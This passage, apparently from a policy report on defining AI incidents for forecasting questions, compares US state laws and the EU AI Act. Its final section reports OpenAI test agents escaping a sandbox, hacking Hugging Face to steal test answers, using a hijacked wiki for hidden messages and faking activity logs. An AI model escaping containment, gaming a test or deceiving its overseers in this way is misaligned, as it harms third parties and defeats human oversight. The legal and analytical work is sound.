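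The answer is therefore Yes if there is good evidence that the buyer relied on the stolen model. Finding that evidence could take a long time. The developer may discover the theft within days, but it has nothing to report under this part of the act until someone is hurt, and it may never learn about the poisoning. The police may investigate the death without learning where the model came from. If the theft happens in 2028 and the death in 2029, the better date is 2029, since a theft that has hurt nobody does not meet the definition.

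A count of critical safety incidents would be a poor measure of how much harm AI causes, because it would include this case, in which one person died, but not the chlorine attack, which seriously injured 60 people.

### Is the definition too narrow?

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the act's limited scope. It argues that the computing and revenue thresholds are clear, and that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment while legislators gather the information they need to improve the rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

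SB 53's narrowness also helps forecasters, because its numbers and closed list of conduct leave less to argue about than SB 1047's "other grave harms" of comparable severity. But it is mainly the developer who knows whether a model meets the computing threshold, and the level of capability that the threshold represents will change. The Reason Foundation warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations after four years. A question that runs until 2030 and copies the threshold could exclude models more capable than those the legislators had in mind.

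From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions of frontier models and developers. Only the Legislature can make the changes, and the department's review does not cover the thresholds for deaths and damage.

Critics cited by CalMatters object that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination, and that the law does not cover systems governments use to score people or deny them services. These may be good reasons to pass other laws, but adding such harms would make the definition much harder to apply in a forecasting question, because they often build up gradually and people disagree about how to measure them and when they become catastrophic. For a forecaster, the omission of large cyberattacks directed by humans is more serious. Those attacks have dates, victims and repair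 costs, and most people would call one that killed thousands a catastrophe.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports SB 53 as a first step but considers it inadequate as a national standard, partly because the act doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a deployed model. The act also has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An event could therefore meet the act's definition without anyone finding out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more favorable to the act but also says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

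Newsom signed two AI auditing laws in September 2026 that may eventually help with verification. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The audits they cover assess a company's internal controls, processes and systems, so they could reveal poor security around a model's weights but would not establish whether a poisoner had used a stolen copy.

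## New York's RAISE Act: a definition rewritten after signature

SB 1047's definition changed as the bill moved through the Legislature, but a definition can also change after a governor has signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and three months later she signed a second act that replaced the RAISE Act's definition of mass harm with California's.

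### From 100 people to more than 50

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it reached Hochul only in December, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how New York customarily settles such disputes. The governor signs the original bill, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. The Senate passed the RAISE Act's chapter amendment 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

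The table compares the text she signed first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
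| Money | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property, leaving out falls in share value |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Conduct | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same three kinds as in SB 53 |
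| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or a smaller model trained on such a model's outputs for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who must report incidents | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
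| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90th day after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The new definition has a lower casualty threshold, but it is narrower in other ways. The $1.2 billion of AI-run frauds discussed under SB 53 would probably have met the old definition but not the new one, because they are thousands of separate incidents and only the new definition requires a single incident. The old text also covered any crime of recklessness, including manslaughter and arson, and had no exclusion for information publicly available elsewhere.

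The old definition was much harder to apply when a person used a model to cause harm. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. Someone resolving a question would have had to judge whether safeguards the developer never built could have helped. Questions about two identical nerve agent attacks could have resolved differently because only one of the developers had neglected an obvious precaution. An earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The 2026 text requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

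### Summaries that no longer hold

A reader who relied on lawyers' summaries in early 2026 could have found either threshold. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill as the Legislature passed it, with a threshold of 100 people. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* analyzes the proposed amendment, because its writers expected it to pass. Both choices were reasonable and clearly disclosed, but a question writer who took the threshold from one article and linked to the other would have written a question that contradicted its source.

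Old summaries also stay online. PolicyRisk's tracker entry for the original bill, *New York S 6953*, gives a threshold of 100 people and a start date 90 days after enactment. The amendment has its own bill number and entry, so someone who searches for the bill Hochul signed in December may never see the amendment.

Summaries written after the amendment also contain errors. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* states that the original law required annual audits and protected whistleblowers. Those provisions were in the earlier print, but the Legislature dropped them before Hochul signed the bill. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, states that the new definition's third kind of conduct requires a model to evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words apply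 only to models that deceive their developers. A question that copied Wiley's version would be stricter than the law and circular, because it would define catastrophic risk partly by an increase in catastrophic risk.

### A question written in January 2026

A forecaster in January 2026 might have asked, "Will a critical harm, as defined in New York's RAISE Act, occur by the end of 2028?" After March, a resolver could read that question in at least three ways. It would have looked precise when it was written because the act was signed and the term had a numbered definition with a round-number threshold.

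A resolver could use the text that Hochul had signed when the question opened, since forecasters had that definition in front of them. Another option is to use the act as it stands at the deadline. The amended act has no definition of "critical harm", so the resolver might then annul the question. A third option is to treat "catastrophic risk" as the successor term and ask whether such a risk has materialized. This reading has some support, because by January the negotiated changes were public and lawyers were already advising clients on them. The question's author might have meant the act with those changes.

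| Event before the end of 2028 | Text signed in December 2025 | Successor term | No such term |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent running on a frontier model releases chlorine and seriously injures 70 people | No | Yes | Annulled |
| Unsupervised agents running on a frontier model steal $1.2 billion in thousands of separate frauds | Probably Yes | Probably No | Annulled |
| A frontier model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 300 people | Yes, if better safeguards could have prevented it | Yes | Annulled |

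Choosing the definition in force on the day of the event would not help. Read literally, the old definition was in force for eight days, from 19 March 2026 (the 90th day after 19 December) until Hochul signed the amendment that postponed the start to 2027. The repeal of the old text and the new text both take effect on 1 January 2027, so an attack in August 2026 would have come under no definition in force.

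Confusion over which definition applies affects forecasts even if no disaster happens. Suppose a forecaster, ignoring monetary damage, sees a 3% chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people and a further 4% chance that the worst incident kills or seriously injures 51 to 99. The right forecast is 3% under the signed text and 7% under the successor term. A forecaster who thinks the resolver is equally likely to use either definition should answer 5%, which is wrong under both.

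### Fixing the text as of a date

Question writers can avoid this problem by tying the question to one version of the law. They could state that "critical harm" has the meaning given in section 1420(7) of bill S6953-B, as signed on 19 December 2025, regardless of later amendments or repeal. The final letter of the bill number matters because the previous print, S6953-A, has a different definition under the same section number. It is safer still to copy the definition into the question, along with the definitions it depends on, such as "frontier model" and "large developer".

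The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, and these could shift the definition without an amendment by settling what a phrase such as "serious injury" means. A question should specify whether rules issued after it opens count. Counting them makes borderline cases easier to resolve, but it lets an agency change the question's meaning after people have made forecasts.

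Freezing the definition in a question's text works poorly when the question also relies on the regulator's findings. From 2028, the New York office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed under the law in force at the time. If a question kept the December 2025 definition but named this report as its source, the report could never settle it, because the office will not be counting critical harms. Question writers who rely on the report should follow the current law instead and warn forecasters that the Legislature may change it.

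### Illinois adopts the same incident definition

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The act copies the four kinds of critical safety incident from the California and New York laws. Developers must report these incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

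The Illinois act's main new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The audits examine whether a company complies with the act, so they might reveal that it failed to report an incident, though that isn't their purpose.

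The shared definition is useful to forecasters because a question can accept a finding from any of three states, so it could still be resolved if one legislature rewrote its law or one office published nothing. But a developer may have to report the same incident to all three, so adding up the states' totals could count it three times. The deadlines also differ. If a company discovers an incident on 20 December 2028, its report is due in New York and Illinois by 23 December and in California by 4 January 2029. A question about whether a company reported an incident in 2028 could therefore have different answers in different states.

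### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could remove all three sources at once, because under the US Constitution valid federal law overrides (preempts) conflicting state law. The Trump administration has tried to achieve something similar without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts this campaign and the argument of Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

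The first real test was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination and had little to do with catastrophes. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its original rules. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

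Congress has come closer to a workable replacement. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contained federal duties to report critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bar on new incident reporting obligations matters most for questions that depend on state reports.

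The November midterms changed the bill's prospects. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) observes that any bill must also survive a possible veto from an administration that wants light regulation. The president may reject a bill that protects strong state laws, and Congress may not pass one that overrides them. Neither side can easily enact a statute in 2027, though a question that runs to 2030 also covers the next presidential election.

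### If a state office loses its role

If Congress ended state incident reporting in August 2027, a question such as "Will a report by Cal OES or New York's Department of Financial Services list at least one critical safety incident by the end of 2029?" could resolve No even if incidents continued. Companies would report to Washington instead, and New York's first report, due in 2028, might never appear. If a state office kept publishing, a report listing no incidents could mean either that none had occurred or that companies no longer had to report them to the state.

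Forecasters would have to account for the possibility that Congress preempts the state laws. If there is a 20% chance that a state report lists an incident provided the laws survive, and a 30% chance that preemption comes first, the right forecast is 14% (70% of 20%).

Floor preemption would be harder to handle than preemption of all state rules. Someone would have to decide which state rules were more protective, perhaps after years of litigation. If the federal reporting deadline were a week, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline might survive while California's 15-day deadline did not. A court could also temporarily suspend a state law, leaving a gap that later reports might not fill.

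A question writer can provide for all this by naming a successor source in advance, such as any federal body that takes over the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the successor may use the term "critical safety incident" more broadly. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the sponsors' July summary, lists stolen weights and loss of control as such incidents without mentioning the death or injury that the state laws require. If the final statute followed that summary, a theft that hurt nobody could resolve the question Yes. The question writer should keep the injury requirement in the question itself and have the platform annul the question if the successor's reports don't show whether anyone was hurt.

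## The EU AI Act's serious incident definition and incident counts

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident", a threshold far below the casualty and dollar thresholds for catastrophic risk in the US state laws. Serious incidents should therefore be common enough to count, so the natural forecasting question is how many will occur. The total depends on what counts as a single incident, which the Act does not specify.

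### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted each kind in its September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | Reading in the draft guidance | Threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Deadline for reporting |
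|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | One death, or for example one injury that needs a hospital stay | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, damage that requires rebuilding, or records lost for good | None specific to infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale | None | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
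| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, an item no longer usable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of its price | More than $1 billion for property, none for the environment | 15 days |

The threshold for nonfatal harm to health is low. The draft includes temporary impairment of a body function, so a broken arm would probably qualify. SB 53 also counts a single injury, but only after a theft of model weights or a loss of control.

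The infrastructure test is stricter because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The gang's chatbot-assisted attack on the hospital network was a serious disruption, but it was irreversible only if something like the patients' records was permanently lost. The 30 deaths would meet the health test anyway, but only if the attack counts as an "incident or malfunctioning" of the chatbot. It may not, because the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and the chatbot did what the gang asked.

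For breaches of rights, the Act omits the word "serious", so read literally, a single breach qualifies. In its draft, the Commission favours a narrower reading, so that authorities don't receive large numbers of reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But it also illustrates indirect harm with one person who is refused a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. Careful readers could disagree about whether that refusal is a serious incident.

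The draft's guidance on property damage can be read two ways. Its main text calls the amount of damage "not decisive", but a footnote adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider monetary value. Suppose an AI-controlled lift crushed a €900 wheelchair, leaving it unusable and causing damage far above 5% of its price. A reader could count the incident based on the main text or exclude it based on the footnote. For environmental harm, the draft lists contamination and disruption of ecosystems, followed by empty brackets where another example should go.

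A question asking whether any serious incident will occur by 2030 would therefore almost certainly resolve Yes. One advantage of the definition over "catastrophic risk" is that it requires the harm or breach to have happened.

### Indirect causes

The Commission's test for causation is whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident or malfunction. The AI system need not be the last cause. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, and a physician who relies on its reading chooses the wrong treatment and harms the patient. In another, a hiring system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

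This test is more definite than SB 53's "materially contribute", but it can be hard to apply. If a system misses a tumor in 2028 and the patient dies in 2030, the death counts only if earlier treatment would have saved the patient, and doctors may disagree about that. A question about incidents in 2028 would also have to specify whether to use the date of the error or the date of the death.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, includes a disclaimer that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the "alleged serious incident". A count of reports can therefore include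 incidents where a causal link was suspected but not established.

### Who has to report

Article 73's reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The EU's overview of the Act lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses loan applicants. Article 3(49) covers any AI system, so a question that uses its definition covers far more events than one that relies on Article 73 reports. The gang's chatbot might cause a serious incident, but an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so its provider would have nothing to report under Article 73.

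Providers report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each member state where the incident occurred. The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, the day the deployer does. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report and complete it later. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, so the Commission should have the closest thing to an EU-wide list, though it may not publish totals.

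The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Act's wording could cover a widespread infringement that is not a serious incident, but the Commission reads it as covering only those that are.

The Commission appears not to have finalized its guidance. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft eight weeks after that deadline and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft. A question writer can quote the draft's tests but should specify that they apply as worded on a given date, as with New York's definition.

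### The Digital Omnibus and Article 73

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that member states had to set up. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

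The Commission had proposed that the countdown to the rules taking effect start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates help forecasters, who would otherwise have to predict a Commission decision as well as the incidents, but a further amendment could still move them.

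Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise says that the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system.

In practice, though, the duty binds almost nobody. It applies to providers of "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the first of the postponed sections. Until December 2027, a company whose hiring software discriminates against women can argue that its product is not yet legally a high-risk system.

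The better reading of the Act is that providers of ordinary commercial systems have no duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 before 2 December 2027, though no court has ruled on this. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The only general exception is for the Act's list of banned practices, so the exemption covers Article 73 too. This makes it hard to argue that Article 73 applies sooner because everyone knows which systems the Act will classify as high-risk and legislators would have postponed the article explicitly if they had wanted to.

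The exemption will also keep incident counts down for years afterwards, because it covers a type and model of system, not just the units already sold. If a company sells the first copy of its exam-scoring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2030 without being subject to Article 73. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

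### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and those that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law. Providers of high-risk systems in either group must report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes.

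The first group has exceptions, including systems for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Cuatrecasas lists biometric systems instead of critical infrastructure among the exceptions, apparently because it confused point 2 of the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, with point 1, which covers biometrics. A question writer who relied on that summary would look in the wrong place for reports about some face-recognition systems.

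Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 incident to the office, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026).

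### How many serious incidents will be reported in 2027?

If a forecasting question is about how many serious incidents will be reported under the AI Act in 2027, the most likely answer for Article 73 reports is zero or close to it. A forecaster who knew only the definition might expect hundreds, given how many Europeans apply for jobs and loans each year.

Providers have no clear duty to report until 2 December 2027, which leaves 30 days of that year. Even then, the duty covers only stand-alone systems that are new to the market or significantly redesigned. Suppose that on 6 December a company launches software that ranks emergency calls. On the 20th, the software ranks a heart attack as minor, and the patient dies. If the company learns of the death on 21 December, its report is due by the 31st and should count towards 2027. If it learns on the 23rd, it has until 2 January 2028. If it instead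 learns of a non-fatal injury on 21 December, it has until 5 January.

A few reports could arrive earlier, because cautious companies may file voluntarily and the Act has separate provisions for incidents during real-world tests of systems not yet on the market. Reports from developers of general-purpose models could easily outnumber all of these. They are also reports of serious incidents "under the AI Act", so two resolvers could reasonably read the same question differently and answer zero and five. The question's author should therefore specify which article of the Act the reports must fall under.

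### One hiring tool, counted five ways

The choice of unit starts to matter once the rules apply and authorities receive many reports. Suppose that in 2029 an employment software company discovers that its hiring tool, launched the year before, has been marking down women. Forty employers in Germany, France, Spain and Poland used the tool, and it wrongly rejected 3,000 applicants. The company sends an initial report, a follow-up and a final report to the authority in each country.

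| What the resolver counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Faulty systems | 1 |
| Authorities that received a report | 4 |
| Forms the provider submitted | 12 |
| Employers that used the tool | 40 |
| Women it wrongly rejected | 3,000 |

The wording of Article 73 gives some support to the lowest total. It requires a report to the authorities of the "Member States where that incident occurred", which implies that a single incident can occur in several countries. The European Commission's narrow reading of rights breaches also supports treating the 3,000 rejections as one incident, since their scale is what makes them reportable. But the Commission's draft form has a field for the reference number assigned by the receiving authority, so this incident would probably have four numbers. Adding up the four countries' totals would give 4, and counting the forms would give 12.

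The employers could add to the total. Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and the Commission interprets this to mean within 24 hours. Deployers can also submit the form. If all 40 employers submitted it, the authorities would hold 52 documents about one fault.

The number of forms also depends on whether the tool's maker built it on its own general-purpose model, though the women's experience is the same either way. If it had, it would have reported once to the AI Office, with perhaps two later updates, making three forms instead of 12. The AI Office would then have passed the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. A resolver who added the AI Office's total to the national totals could count that incident twice.

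Totals can also fall. The form lets a provider close a case as "Final (Non-reportable incident)" if it investigates and finds that the event did not qualify. If the hiring company did this in all four countries, a resolver who counted initial reports in January could find four, and one who counted confirmed incidents in June could find none. The form also lists eight categories of harm, one of which, "All other reportable incidents", doesn't correspond to any harm in Article 3(49). If providers may choose more than one category, an accident that kills someone and destroys a building could be counted twice in a breakdown by type of harm.

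A question about the number of incidents should therefore define what counts as one incident, for example one fault in one AI system, however many countries, forms or victims it involves. It also needs a source that groups reports in that way, but the form has no field for linking one country's report to another's. Asking whether at least one incident will be reported avoids most of these disputes, because counts of 1, 4 and 12 would all resolve the question as Yes, but reports that providers later withdraw would still be a problem.

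### Deaths that Article 73 leaves out

Other EU laws already require companies to report many accidents, and the AI Act is designed to avoid duplicate reports. For AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components, Article 73 requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. If diagnostic software missed tumors and 12 patients died, the manufacturer would report the deaths under the medical-device rules, and the total for Article 73 would not change. If the software missed tumors mainly in one ethnic group, the provider might also have to report discrimination, and the 12 deaths would then appear in the AI Act's figures as a rights breach. The draft guidance uses misread medical images to explain indirect causation, but imaging software is usually a medical device, so most such cases would not be reported under Article 73.

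A similar limit applies to stand-alone systems whose providers already have "equivalent" reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's draft applies it to AI used in power, water, gas and road traffic, because operators in these sectors already report disruptions under laws on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Act's wording is narrower, since the limit depends on whether the *provider* has such duties, and a software company that supplies a power grid may have none. If its software destroyed a substation, the company could follow the draft and report nothing, or follow the Act and report within two days. Under the draft, the event would still be a serious incident, but nobody would have to report it under Article 73.

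Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships, because they have their own safety laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The draft guidance predates this change and still lists machinery as covered. For other products, such as lifts and toys, a provider may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and the product's own law. The form has a field for reports under other laws, which would help a resolver remove duplicates if the authorities released that information.

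These exclusions make the count a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. Suppose that in 2029 the diagnostic software kills 12 patients, a factory robot kills a worker, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and the hiring tool rejects 3,000 women in four countries. Even if companies report everything they should, which they have often failed to do under older reporting systems, the national totals under Article 73 could add up to four, all from the hiring tool. Resolving a question about deaths caused by AI in Europe would also require reports about medical devices, vehicles and machinery, and evidence of whether AI was involved in each death.

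## OpenAI's 2026 incidents under California and EU law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and officials in California and Brussels had to apply their new legal definitions to a real event. No injuries are known and the reported losses were small, so the break-in is a test of how these laws apply near their minimum thresholds.

### The three incidents

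OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

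The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents were involved, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

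That spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months, they wrote about 18,000 posts on it, using it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment (a model doing things its developer did not intend).

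The facts of a third incident are in dispute. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

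### Was the Hugging Face hack a critical safety incident?

In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena tested the hack against SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. They ruled out three because each requires actual harm. An escape that injures nobody doesn't meet the definition of loss of control, although that category best matches an ordinary description of the event and the Attorney General's complaint refers to OpenAI's "loss of control". The hack also fell far below the casualty and damage thresholds for a materialized catastrophic risk.

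The remaining category is deception, which requires that the model deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena saw arguments both for and against the first condition being met. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they might have just used every means available, and nobody outside the company knew in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when the research nonprofit METR published an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

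*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters of the think tank Centre for European Policy, gives concealment less weight. Drawing on a 5 August talk by two OpenAI employees, it argues that the main difficulty was finding the relevant reasoning among millions of records. That may explain why OpenAI missed the warning signs, but SB 53 doesn't require deception to be the main reason monitoring failed. A model that fakes its logs is deceiving whoever reads them, so the first condition now looks likely to be met.

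The second condition is probably met too. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's article is too broad in stating that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

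Arnold and Llerena expected the third condition to be the hardest to satisfy. An ability to hack without human help makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and an attack that injured nobody and cost little is far from a catastrophe. One could reasonably reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and that the hack was one. It would still be disputed whether the hack showed that a billion-dollar attack had become materially more likely, or only revealed a danger that already existed. The act provides no way to measure this.

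All three conditions must hold for an event to be a critical safety incident. If the first two are each 80% likely, the third is 40% likely, and they are independent, the chance is about 26%. "No" is the better answer, but a careful reader could defend "Yes".

### "Did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

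Snow's statement is the closest thing to an official ruling on the definition so far. A forecasting platform would have good reason to rely on it, because it came within a month of the hack from a senior official at the office that receives the reports. But the phrase doesn't specify which condition the hack failed to meet. Snow also spoke before METR published its evidence about the faked logs. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report, so Snow's view doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

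A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't show whether this incident was reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If companies aren't complying, the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing reportable happened.

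A question's wording would determine how much Snow's remark matters. If the criteria required Cal OES to "confirm" a critical safety incident, the remark would support No, and the question would stay open until its deadline in case the office changed its position. If the criteria required only that an incident meet the definition, the platform's staff could treat the remark as expert opinion and still consider later evidence.

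### The state's investigation

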